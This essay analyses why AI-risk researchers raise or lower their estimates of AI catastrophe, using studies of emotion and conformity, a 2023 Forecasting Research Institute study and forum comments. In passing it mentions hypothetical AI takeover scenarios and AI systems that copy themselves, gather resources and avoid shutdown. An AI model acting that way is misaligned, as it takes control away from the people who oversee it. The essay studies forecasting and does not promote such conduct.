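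Different unpleasant feelings can move risk estimates in opposite directions. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied 973 Americans after the attacks of September 2001 and found that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. In a follow-up, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues found the same pattern. They also found that people's estimates had changed over the year and that people did not recognise the change, much like the students who forgot their views on busing.

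These experiments show that an emotional prompt can shift an answer given soon afterwards. They are weaker evidence about an estimate that a forecaster publishes and stands by for months. A forecaster also has an earlier estimate to compare with, which most people lack when asked how common a danger is. A bad week could plausibly add a few points to an estimate, but the change would last only if the mood did, or if the forecaster published that week and never reconsidered the estimate.

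Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating describes a longer-lasting effect of feeling on his estimate. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and he decided that 5% was too low. He had accepted the argument for worry in the abstract but, at a gut level, still expected life to go on as normal.

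He gives a numerical example about GPT-6, which was then a future model. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 42%. But if the danger feels remote, they may guess only 20% for the first case, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. When the model arrives and is as impressive as they expected, the danger feels real and they raise their estimate to 50%. That is a rise of 32 points, compared with 8 for someone who started at 42%, although both had thought a scary smart model equally likely.

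The same gap can make estimates fall. Someone may have predicted for years that the next models would be polite and obedient, and still feel relieved after a month of working with one. Carlsmith would take that relief seriously, because he generally trusts his reactions to things he has seen up close over those he had at a distance. He also counts a future loss of fear as evidence that he is too afraid now. He makes an exception for known biases, such as a fear of flying that raises a passenger's estimate of the chance of a crash once she is on the plane.

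Familiarity could bias people's estimates. Carlsmith notes that people quickly get used to new technology, and that an AI feat that once sounded alarming can seem harmless when it happens at home on an ordinary day. An author who feels relieved may therefore be correcting an exaggerated picture of the danger, or may just have got used to the technology. If the author had written down beforehand what AI behaviour would be reassuring, and why, that could help readers tell the difference.

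### Other people's opinions

Psychologists distinguish two ways other people's opinions can change an estimate. Under informational influence, a person treats others' answers as evidence, because they may know something she doesn't. Under normative influence, she changes her answer to fit in or avoid looking foolish. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% but publishes 5% to avoid seeming alarmist is responding to normative influence, and her belief has not changed.

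Informational influence can mislead a group even when everyone wants to be right. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students for accurate answers to factual questions and let them revise their answers over several rounds. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. AI researchers who read one another's estimates before publishing their own risk converging in the same way, with more confidence but no more accuracy.

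People are also bad at noticing this kind of influence. In Latané and Darley's experiments, which Nisbett and Wilson review, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants denied that the others had affected them, no matter how the researchers phrased the question. So if an author's list of reasons does not mention colleagues, that is only weak evidence that colleagues played no part.

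At the Harvard event on AI extinction risk, where far more people raised their estimates than lowered them, the size of the shift depended on how much people already knew. Kestin and Soares report these results:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
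| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity and estimates were not significantly correlated, so different starting points don't readily explain the pattern. Newcomers had more to learn, which fits informational influence. If the audience had only wanted to please the speaker, we might expect well-informed people to have changed their estimates too, though they may be better at resisting. But the table can't separate learning from deference, because newcomers also have the most reason to defer to someone who has studied the subject.

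The figures for experts come from only ten people, two of whom changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so a persuasive talk may have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower. The study also had no comparison group, and without a later survey it can't show whether the new estimates lasted even a week.

People feel less pressure to conform when they answer anonymously. If the same group gives higher figures for the same question in anonymous surveys than under their own names, normative influence is a likely reason. The pressure could also be upwards, because in some AI safety organisations a very low estimate may be embarrassing.

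### The marks each driver leaves

Each driver tends to leave traces in a written explanation.

| Driver | Likely marks in the text |
|---|---|
| New evidence | A particular result, its date, and what the author had expected instead |
| A new argument | A step the author used to accept and now rejects, perhaps with no recent event |
| Redefinition | Outcomes, deadlines or conditions that differ between the two figures |
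| Deference | A new figure close to that of people the author respects, or technical reasons that closely follow theirs |
| Mood | Broad remarks about how things feel, and similar shifts on unrelated risks |
| Steerability impressions | Anecdotes about using current models, with little about more capable ones |
| Personal or professional interest | A new job or source of funding near the date of the change |
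| Noise | A small change, and reasons that were all available before it |

These marks are only clues, because someone who defers to colleagues may also learn their arguments, and someone who joins an AI company may see evidence there that outsiders can't. A careful writer can also remove the marks unintentionally by cutting anecdotes and keeping whatever sounds most rigorous.

Dated records are harder to revise afterwards. If Mira's notes from March describe the oversight result and her estimate fell in April, she did not invent the reason later to explain the fall. But the notes don't prove that the result changed her estimate, since she may have recorded dozens of results that month, including discouraging ones. Notes that also cover bad news are therefore more useful than a folder of encouraging papers.

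Better still, she could write conditional predictions before the news arrives, such as "if the oversight experiments succeed I'll go to 12%, and if they fail I'll go to 28%". Readers can then compare her new estimate with the prediction. If she goes to 5%, either something besides the result has moved her or she misjudged how she would respond to it. The counterfactual check can also use her written prediction instead of her guess after the event.

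Readers can see deference in the separate record that Aird recommends if the author publishes both views from before and after the change. Suppose Mira's inside view stays at 20% while her all-things-considered view falls from 20% to 10%. Most of her change then comes from other people's opinions or from doubts about her own judgement. She should write down her inside view before she starts discussing the question with colleagues, because after months of discussion she may no longer know what she would have thought without them.

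Readers can also compare Mira's reasons with an outsider's guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson did. They can show someone who follows the field her two figures and their dates, without her explanation, and ask for the likely reasons for the change. If the guesses match the reasons Mira gave, hers may still be correct, but they contain little that only she could know.

The removal test checks whether an estimate moves back when a stated reason stops being true. Suppose Mira says new regulation divided her odds of catastrophe by 1.5, and governments repeal it a year later. If nothing else has changed, her odds should rise by the same factor, which would raise her estimate from 5% to about 7%. If her estimate stays at 5% and she can't name another reason that has replaced the regulation, the regulation probably lowered her estimate less than she claimed.

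A weak reason may be impossible to test this way. If Mira rounds to the nearest five points, she would report both 5% and 7% as 5%. But if she had said her odds halved because models behaved well, her estimate should return to nearly 10% once new models began to disobey instructions. Rounding would not hide a change that large.

The estimate need not return to exactly the earlier level. The repeal might show that governments are less reliable than Mira had thought, which would justify a figure above 7%. A second safeguard that makes the regulation unnecessary, or other good news in the same month, could instead keep her estimate lower. She should be able to name any such offsetting reason, and it is more convincing if she mentioned it before the repeal.

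Asking Mira to imagine the repeal is a weaker check than waiting for one. Nisbett and Wilson gave some people an extract from a novel with a passage removed. These readers predicted that the passage would have increased the emotional impact, but it made no detectable difference to the people who had read it. Mira's answer about an imagined repeal could also be plausible but wrong, so she should write it down and compare it with what she does if the repeal happens.

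## Six researchers who lowered their estimates during a 2023 study

In April and May 2023, 22 people in a study by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also said repeatedly what their estimate would be if, for example, the United States regulated AI or respected researchers became less worried. Few people record such predictions. During the same eight weeks, 16 of the 22 changed their estimates, and most of those 16 explained why. Readers can therefore compare the changes participants predicted with those they actually made.

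The Forecasting Research Institute released the report on 11 March 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), came out in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*.

### Two groups and eight weeks

Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. All eleven had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. They expected everyone in this group to give an estimate above 10%, but two started below that.

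Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the earlier tournament argued for four months without either side changing the other's views much, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly, so participants in the 2023 study read background material, debated on a private forum and spoke one to one with a member of the other group every two weeks. In these calls each tried to summarise the other's view, and the pair looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed almost as much as before.

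Catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people living in a working economy would not count.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If one participant in the concerned group had not moved from 25% to 20%, that group's median would have stayed at 25% despite its five other revisions. The largest revision, from 60% to 30%, had no effect on the median.

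### The six revisions

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The other five stayed at 35%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 9%. If each of the six had been as likely to go up as down, the chance of all six falling would have been 1 in 64, so random variation is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

| Participant | Before | After | Odds divided by | Stated reason |
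|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 1.5 | An AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | Public awareness has made coordination and a slowdown more likely |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | 1.3 | Relevant people are taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | 1.4 | *Homo sapiens*' record of driving related species extinct is less bleak than assumed |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | 1.2 | The first estimate had largely left out regulation |
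| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | 1.7 | None |

The six falls add up to 55 percentage points. Half of the people who became less worried, Participants 2, 6 and 8, cited the response of governments or the public. Their estimates fell by a combined 38 points, but Participant 2 alone accounts for 30 of those.

Participant 11's fall from 4% to 2.4% is only 1.6 percentage points, but it cut the odds by a factor of 1.7, more than Participant 1's ten-point fall did. It is the group's second-largest change in odds and the only one without an explanation.

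The published averages contain a small error. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, but the individual estimates average 28.4% at the start and 23.4% at the end. That 0.4-point gap amounts to about five percentage points in the group's total, so the published figure may omit one revision of that size. Leaving out either Participant 6's or Participant 7's revision gives 23.8%. Participant 7's is more likely to have been left out, because the reported median of 20% already includes Participant 6's.

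### An outcome that stopped counting

Participant 1's expectations hardly changed. Discussions on the forum had drawn this person's attention to futures in which an AI takes over and people survive, at least for a while. For instance, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep some humans to trade with distant aliens. Participant 1 now gave such futures 10%, and the catastrophe estimate had fallen by the same amount.

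The fall therefore reflects a change in what Participant 1 counted as a catastrophe, although the wording of the question stayed the same. Participant 1 stopped counting some futures as catastrophes but still put the probability of some kind of AI takeover at about 65%. For anyone who counts losing control to AI as doom, the estimate did not fall, or perhaps fell slightly, since Participant 1 did not say how likely survival after a takeover had seemed before. The study would still have counted it as a collapse if only a few hundred thousand people survived for a million years.

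### The public response of spring 2023

OpenAI had just released GPT-4 when the study began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Several forum authors also cited this reaction when they lowered their estimates. In the study, Participant 2 relied on this reason most, describing a fall from 60% to 30% as "partially driven" by better prospects for coordination and for slowing or stopping AI research. As evidence, Participant 2 cited a shift in public awareness that had culminated in a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. The statement appeared on 30 May, a day before the study's main activities ended, so Participant 2 wrote this when the news was at its height.

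The counterfactual check implies that if this news caused the whole fall, Participant 2 gave it at most about a 57% chance beforehand. If Participant 2 gave it a 50% chance, a spring without such news should have raised the estimate to 90%. With a 25% chance, the estimate should have risen to 70%. Those figures are coherent, and it is plausible that the news surprised Participant 2. Participant 6 wrote that people's reactions over the same months had exceeded already fairly high expectations.

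The size of the drop is a bigger problem for this explanation. Suppose Participant 2 put the risk at 70% without a slowdown in AI research and at 10% with one. Lowering the overall estimate from 60% to 30% would then imply that the chance of a slowdown had risen from 17% to 67%. Two months of public attention and a signed statement would have had to cause that increase.

The word "partially" makes the account easier to believe. If the news divided the odds by 1.9 and something else divided them by 1.9 again, the chance of a slowdown needed to rise only to about 42%. But then half of the change, measured in odds, has no stated cause. Participant 2 may have had other good reasons and left them out, or the excitement of that week may have caused the rest.

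Participants 6 and 8 made much smaller claims. Participant 6's change required a factor of only 1.3. If Participant 6 had expected the strong reaction with 50% probability, a weaker one should have raised their estimate from 25% to 30%.

Participant 8 lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%, mostly because the original figure had hardly taken regulation into account. On reflection, they thought it "somewhat likely" that at least the European Union and the United States would pass rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the rules would have to remove about a quarter of the risk when passed to explain the change. That is optimistic but not unreasonable. The news may have prompted the correction, though someone who followed policy carefully could have made it a year earlier.

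Five concerned participants kept their estimates through the same spring. They may have expected the reaction, thought it would fade or doubted that regulation would help. The removal test could show how much the news mattered to the three who cited it, because their estimates should have risen again if attention faded or regulation stalled. The test requires later estimates from the same people, but the study ended too soon to collect them.

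### Old facts, and arguments from the other side

Participant 7 lowered their estimate because of new evidence about prehistory, rather than anything that happened in 2023. Many in the concerned group reasoned from the history of life on Earth, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Participant 7 had used the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate a probability, and then found evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought. Because Participant 7 identified a single input and the direction in which it changed, another researcher could have checked the explanation if the organisers had not removed the link to the evidence to protect the participant's identity.

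The explanations may also omit the influence of the sceptics. All six participants moved towards the sceptics' position, and three said that society would respond to the danger, as the sceptics had been arguing for weeks. One sceptic, given the alias Blake, thought the concerned group underestimated humanity's collective instinct for self-preservation. The sceptics were also more hopeful about regulation. They gave a median 50% chance that the United States would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, against 36% in the concerned group. Participant 8 reported having thought more deeply about regulation, and the newspapers, a sceptic on a video call, or both could have prompted this.

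The earlier tournament is a rough comparison. Its participants argued for twice as long, before GPT-4 and the public reaction to it, and Karger and colleagues found no material change in their estimates. This makes the news a more likely cause of the 2023 revisions than the discussions. But the concerned participants in 2023 were different people, and regular one-to-one calls may persuade people better than a tournament.

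Self-interest is a less likely explanation for these changes. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. If the six had that motive, it would have discouraged them from lowering their estimates.

### What the participants had predicted

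The organisers turned the participants' ideas for cruxes into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the answer was no, and ranked the questions by value of information, the expected change in belief.

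The concerned group's top question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Its value was 8.9% of the maximum possible, although participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign. The questions about policy and public opinion ranked well below it. The table gives the concerned group's median answers, with one question about researchers' opinions for comparison. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

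| Event by 2030 | Rank out of 37 | Chance | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved | 2 | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| The US is implementing at least four of twelve proposed AI policies (quick forecast) | 9 | 65% | 20% | 23% | 0.40% |
| The US has implemented at least five of the twelve (longer forecast) | 16 | 36% | 18% | 28% | 0.44% |
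| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 20 | 25% | 17% | 22% | 0.71% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | 22 | 5% | 9% | 22% | 0.27% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 25 | 5% | 25% | 21% | 0.13% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | Joint last | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0% |

Rosenberg and colleagues point out an apparent inconsistency. Concerned participants often expected policy to make little difference to their estimates, yet a few of them then lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers and the public were paying more attention, which was enough even without new laws.

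The conflict is weaker for the longer forecast about the twelve policies than for the quick forecasts. All eleven concerned participants answered that question, and all said regulation would lower their estimate. By the group's median figures, someone who gives regulation a 36% chance has an estimate of about 24%. If the news raised that chance to 60%, the estimate would fall to about 22%. Participant 8's three-point fall is close to that. Participant 6's five-point fall would require regulation to become nearly 90% likely, unless the news also reassured this person in other ways. On these figures, even certainty about regulation could not produce Participant 2's thirty-point fall.

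Participant 2, however, wrote about slowing or stopping research, so the question about an international pause is a better match. That question ranks low mainly because the group thought a pause very unlikely. If one happened, the median estimate would drop to 9%. A person who came to see a pause as a real possibility could therefore lower their estimate a good deal without contradicting the ranking. To halve it, by the group's median figures, they would have to consider a pause about 88% likely.

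The wording of the questions could explain some of the remaining gap. Participants had to imagine that an event had happened, and most seem to have considered what else it would suggest about the world. Strict regulation in 2030 might make AI safer, but it might also mean that AI had done something that frightened legislators, and these two effects could nearly cancel out. The same reasoning may explain why the median estimate was higher when participants imagined many Americans coming to see AI as the country's biggest problem. In spring 2023, by contrast, participants could see that the alarm had followed the release of a chatbot and not a disaster, so they could take it as good news about how readily people respond.

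Group medians can also hide changes in individual estimates. Only five concerned participants answered the question about American public opinion, and only five answered the quick question about the twelve policies. The people who later cited policy may not have been among them. Individual answers also varied enormously. For example, most of the concerned group would have become more worried if evaluators had found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But a participant with the alias Ume would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only a well-aligned system would reveal such abilities to its testers.

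Outsiders could investigate this further with the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public release of the study's data. It lists each person's forecasts under an alias and gives their overall estimate alongside each question, and that estimate sometimes changes from one question to the next. These changes might show roughly when someone's estimate fell, and whether the people who changed their estimates because of policy news had predicted that they wouldn't. The table of revisions identifies people by number instead of alias, so matching them to the data would involve some guesswork.

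Or the predictions may have been poor. The organisers asked twice about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, supposing the disasters happened raised the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, it lowered the estimate to 17%. Not everyone answered both versions, but the group went from treating the disasters as among the most alarming events to treating them as mildly reassuring. Individual answers also varied widely, with one person giving a 90% chance of catastrophe after such disasters and another giving 6%. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction of an answer, a ten-minute forecast about regulation is weak evidence of how someone will respond to it.

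With these allowances, the revisions of Participants 6 and 8 roughly match what the group predicted, but Participant 2's is still an outlier. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how informative each person's best question was. For the median concerned participant, it was equivalent to a question with a 20% chance of lowering an estimate from 25% to about 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to about 30%. Such a person would expect their estimate to move by about 7.5 points on learning the answer. Participant 2's estimate moved four times as far in eight weeks, before most of the events in the questions had time to happen.

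### When peers change their minds

Both groups said they would change their estimates substantially if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more, up from 0.38%. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, but would have raised their own estimate to 1% if it happened, ten times the group's starting estimate. For the concerned group, the question about the five alignment researchers was the second most informative overall and the most informative of those due for an answer by 2030. One of the five was Nate Soares, who later spoke at the Harvard event.

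Each group cared much less about the other's experts than about its own. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their estimates at all. The concerned group would have given some weight to the superforecasters' views, but the question about superforecasters captured only 0.43% of the maximum value for this group, compared with 2.43% for the question about alignment researchers.

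Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects informational influence more than normative influence, since trusted peers would presumably change their minds only after learning something important. They leave separating the two to future work. When asked about alignment researchers, a sceptic with the alias Gus similarly said it would "depend on why they are changing their mind".

A question about experts' opinions would probably rank high even if no participant deferred to experts. A treaty, a technical breakthrough or a run of reassuring experiments could each persuade alignment researchers, so a question about their opinions covers more possibilities than a question about one law. To measure deference, the organisers could have asked each participant two versions of the question. In one, the researchers halve their estimates and publish their evidence. In the other, the participant has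 already seen the same evidence and then learns that the researchers have halved their estimates. Any further change in the participant's own estimate in the second version would come from the researchers' opinions alone.

None of the six concerned participants said that somebody else's estimate had influenced them, but several sceptics did. Participant 12 raised an estimate partly because another person's was much higher than expected. Participant 19 doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, and added, "Wisdom of the crowds." Participant 18 raised an estimate partly because Geoffrey Hinton and others who had helped to develop the technology were worried.

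Participant 18 and Participant 2 drew opposite conclusions from similar events. When leading figures warn the public about AI, their warning is evidence that the danger is real, but it also makes a protective response more likely. Participant 18 was a sceptic who had given the danger little weight, so the evidence of danger mattered more. Participant 2 already thought catastrophe more likely than not, and learned more from the warning about the likely response than about the danger.

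### Sceptics who moved without any news

Ten of the eleven sceptics also changed their estimates. Five raised them, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Some cited events but interpreted them differently. Participant 12, who went from 3% to 2%, expected new regulation to restrict open-source work and so stall the technology. Participant 17 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people would be less inclined to regulate it.

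Others lowered their estimates because they noticed a problem with their own numbers. Participant 13 went from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations made for another question. Participant 18 had raised an estimate to 0.3%, but then looked more closely at the definition of collapse while preparing for a call. World output of under $1 trillion would mean an economy more than 99% smaller than today's, which suggested that at least 85% of people had died. This made the outcome seem less likely, and the participant lowered the estimate to 0.2%. Both explanations are persuasive because the forecasters, who had learned nothing new about AI, did not claim that they had.

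Participant 16, a sceptic, admitted to having hedged the 0.2% estimate given in the study. Working through a series of questions from Carlsmith that break the risk into steps had produced a probability about a hundred times lower, roughly 0.002%. Participant 16 gave the higher figure because of a dislike of forecasting 0%, the difficulty of seeing so far ahead, and a feeling that so many decimal places were unjustified. Participant 16 then halved the estimate to 0.1%. The calculation supports a far larger cut, unless the hedge was sensible, in which case there was little reason to halve the estimate. The explanation therefore covers why the old figure was too high, but not why the new one is 0.1%.

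At still lower probabilities, estimates can change by large factors for little stated reason. Participant 19 cut an estimate of 0.1% without giving a reason and, even after the doubling, finished at 0.02%. Participant 21, whose estimate began at one in a hundred million, once multiplied it by ten "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Measured in odds, that revision is nearly three times the size of Participant 2's, but it changed the probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A forecaster has little basis for choosing between one in ten million and one in a million.

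## Forum comments of 2020 to 2024 that explain a lower estimate

The 2023 study recorded every participant's figures, but people who explain a revision in a forum comment report their own, often from memory, and some give none. Three such explanations appeared between 2020 and 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The earliest is also useful because it dates from 2020, when there were no well-behaved chat assistants to reassure anyone.

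### Safety teams in 2020

A LessWrong poll dated 20 November 2020 asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as any human at nearly all economically relevant mental work, would cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and respondents were to assume that everyone working on alignment would continue. One respondent answered 85%, noticed that the next-highest answers were 80% and 76%, and asked why everyone was so optimistic. They wondered whether the problem had turned out to be easier or civilisation more competent.

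Another respondent replied that their own estimate had gone from roughly two-thirds to one-half because the big AI projects had safety teams that were doing really good work. That halves the odds, from 2 to 1. But the same person had entered 58% in the poll because they were "feeling pessimistic". At 58% the odds are 1.38, so a passing mood had undone almost half of the revision, measured in log odds. The mood raised the estimate, so it can't explain the fall, but it does show that this person held the number loosely.

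Other answers to the poll give a rough idea of whether safety teams could justify a factor of 2. Respondents estimated the risk if the alignment research community, which included the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, stopped its work. One person put the risk at 60% without the community's work and 40% with it, a factor of 2.25 in the odds. By those figures, the commenter's good news about a few company teams lowered the odds nearly as much as the whole community's future work would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later joined OpenAI, answered 93% and 53%, a factor of almost 12. By his figures, the teams could halve the odds and still account for only part of the community's effect.

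Another respondent objected to Kokotajlo's figures, which implied a 43% chance that the community would solve a problem nobody else would solve, but only a 7% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the community. The respondent argued that companies want their systems to behave as intended, so if a small community can solve the problem, ordinary developers have a fair chance of solving it too. Kokotajlo answered that he had made both judgements "quickly and intuitively". On reflection he kept the 7% and wondered whether he had been too optimistic about the community.

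It is unclear whether the safety teams were news to the commenter. OpenAI and DeepMind had employed safety researchers for years and had published joint work in 2017, so the teams' existence was not new. The quality of their recent work could have been a surprise, but the commenter did not say when they had held the two-thirds estimate, so readers can't look up what the teams produced in between. If the commenter had thought the teams equally likely to do good or poor work, finding that they did poor work should have raised the estimate from two-thirds to 83%.

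A reader also could not easily separate this reason from the mood of the forum. The poll showed people's names beside their predictions, and one respondent mentioned trying not to be swayed too much by others. Another admitted being tempted to understate the danger so that readers would not drive themselves crazy over it. Kokotajlo also found it encouraging that OpenAI and DeepMind took safety "mildly seriously", which he credited to members of the community who worked there. The commenter may have reached the same view alone by studying the teams' papers, or may have picked it up from people like Kokotajlo.

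The commenter is very unlikely to have lowered their estimate because AI models seemed easy to steer. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given and often ignored instructions, and ChatGPT was still two years away. So at least one person halved their odds of catastrophe on institutional grounds alone, and when later authors cite safety teams or regulation, readers needn't assume that the real cause was a pleasant chatbot. One comment isn't enough to establish how common this is, or why people lowered their estimates after 2022.

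The reason given in 2020 later weakened. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If much of the good work left with them, the commenter's odds should have risen part of the way back towards 2. A new estimate from the commenter, made after those departures, would test the original explanation better than anything in the comment.

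### Kokotajlo's fall from 85% to 70%

Kokotajlo's own estimates cover a longer period. In mid-2023, replying to an outsider's sceptical essay, he put the probability of AI doom at 70%. Another forum member remembered him saying 85% "a short while ago" and asked what had changed. Kokotajlo did not dispute the earlier figure, but warned that he felt much more "uncertain and unstable" about this number than about his forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He then gave his reasons.

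| When | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 53% | Existential catastrophe caused by AGI |
| Before the 2023 comment | 85%, as another member remembered it | "Doom" |
| Mid-2023 | 70% | "Doom", which for him included an AI takeover that people survive |
| June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or severely harms humanity |
| August 2026 | 70% | Things go horribly wrong |

His odds grew about fivefold between 2020 and the 85% estimate, then shrank by a factor of 2.4 in 2023. He was still more worried than he had been in 2020, but someone who read only the 2023 comment would learn only that he had become less worried.

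Most of his reasons concerned how people were reacting to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. The public and elites had responded better than he expected to an open letter calling for a pause and to podcast appearances by the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he thought both were "incompetently executed". The big AI companies had acknowledged that superintelligence might come soon, that it might kill everyone, and that regulation was needed. OpenAI, where he then worked, was paying more attention to these issues internally. He also mentioned some encouraging research into the inner workings of models, though he said it did not come close to solving the problem.

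Kokotajlo was unusually careful to separate new information from what he already expected. Start-ups were rushing to build on AutoGPT, a program that let a language model pursue goals with little supervision, and Google DeepMind was planning a very large AGI project. He thought both developments were bad but did not change his estimate, as Carlsmith recommends for foreseeable events, because he had already "priced in" a race between companies. He added that capabilities were almost exactly on the path he had laid out in his scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which AI took over in 2027.

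The size of the fall, from 85% to 70%, is harder to justify. Kokotajlo said it was becoming unlikely that companies would deny the danger and governments would believe them until it was too late. The most likely bad future, in which governments regulate but fail to buy much time, remained possible. If that future was the most likely all along, the first accounted for at most half of the original 85%, or 42.5 percentage points. Ruling out the first completely would then leave 42.5 points of bad outcomes out of a remaining 57.5, or 74%. He said only that events were on track to rule it out, so a fall to 70% also requires good regulation to have become noticeably more likely in its own right. He did say that it looked "somewhat more likely".

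Elsewhere in the discussion he divided up his remaining hope. About two-thirds of it, or 20 percentage points, came from the chance that people would coordinate to hold off the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. The rest, his technical hope, came mostly from the chance of finding a good goal to train into AI systems, such as honesty. When his estimate was 85%, he had only 15 points of hope in total. If 10 of those points were technical, the events of one spring must have quadrupled his hope from coordination, from 5 points to 20. If both parts doubled instead, his technical hope doubled because of research that he described as "cool progress".

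Someone surprised by the news could make such a change. To pass the counterfactual check, Kokotajlo must have given this news at most a 50% chance beforehand. If he gave it a 25% chance, a disappointing spring should have raised his estimate to 90%. His remark about the public's reaction makes a probability of around 25% believable.

Some of the fall may also be noise. When someone pressed him on the 70%, he said doom looked more likely to him than safety, but he felt too uncertain and humble to say 90%. An estimate of 85% fits that description about as well as 70%.

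### After OpenAI disappointed him

One of Kokotajlo's reasons soon stopped being true, so we can apply the removal test. He left OpenAI in April 2024 and said in a statement to the New York Post (2024) that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". The newspaper still gave his estimate as 70%. According to Hamamoto's *Don't misread what the 70% means* (2026), he repeated that figure on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. By then he had also seen many of OpenAI's safety researchers leave.

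How much the estimate should have risen depends on how much weight he had given to OpenAI's behaviour. If it was one of five equally strong reasons, losing it should have taken him back to about 74%, which he might well still have called 70%. If it had accounted for half of the change in odds, he should have returned to about 78%. Good news elsewhere, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up after his comment, could have offset the loss. He may also have given little weight to OpenAI's new attitude in 2023. But the lack of movement is evidence against the company's behaviour having been a main cause of the fall.

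Kokotajlo's estimate stayed the same when he left OpenAI, which is also slight evidence against self-interest as the reason it was low. A sceptical reader might have suspected that his job was keeping it down, because he praised the company's internal efforts while he worked there.

In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year. Kokotajlo had told the forum in 2023 that longer timelines would make him much more optimistic. But his scenario had already put an AI takeover in 2027, so expecting superintelligence that year is no reason for his estimate to rise, and the comparison still holds.

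Kokotajlo called his 70% estimate unstable, but it has stayed steady. He may have reconsidered it each time and found that good and bad news cancelled out. Or, once journalists had begun to quote it, he may have come to treat it as a public position and seen little reason to adjust it by a few points. Other people's summaries have also repeated the figure. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) attributes an estimate of "up to a 70% chance" to the whole group of current and former staff who had issued warnings that June.

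### The same news, and more pessimism

Another commenter in the 2023 discussion agreed that events were going better than their median prediction, but had become more pessimistic. They thought events were ruling out both the especially bad futures and the especially good ones, which had given them most of their hope. The good futures were one where AI progress stalled before reaching human level and one where humanity handled the danger very competently. In the second, the leading companies would already have been making serious efforts to avoid a race.

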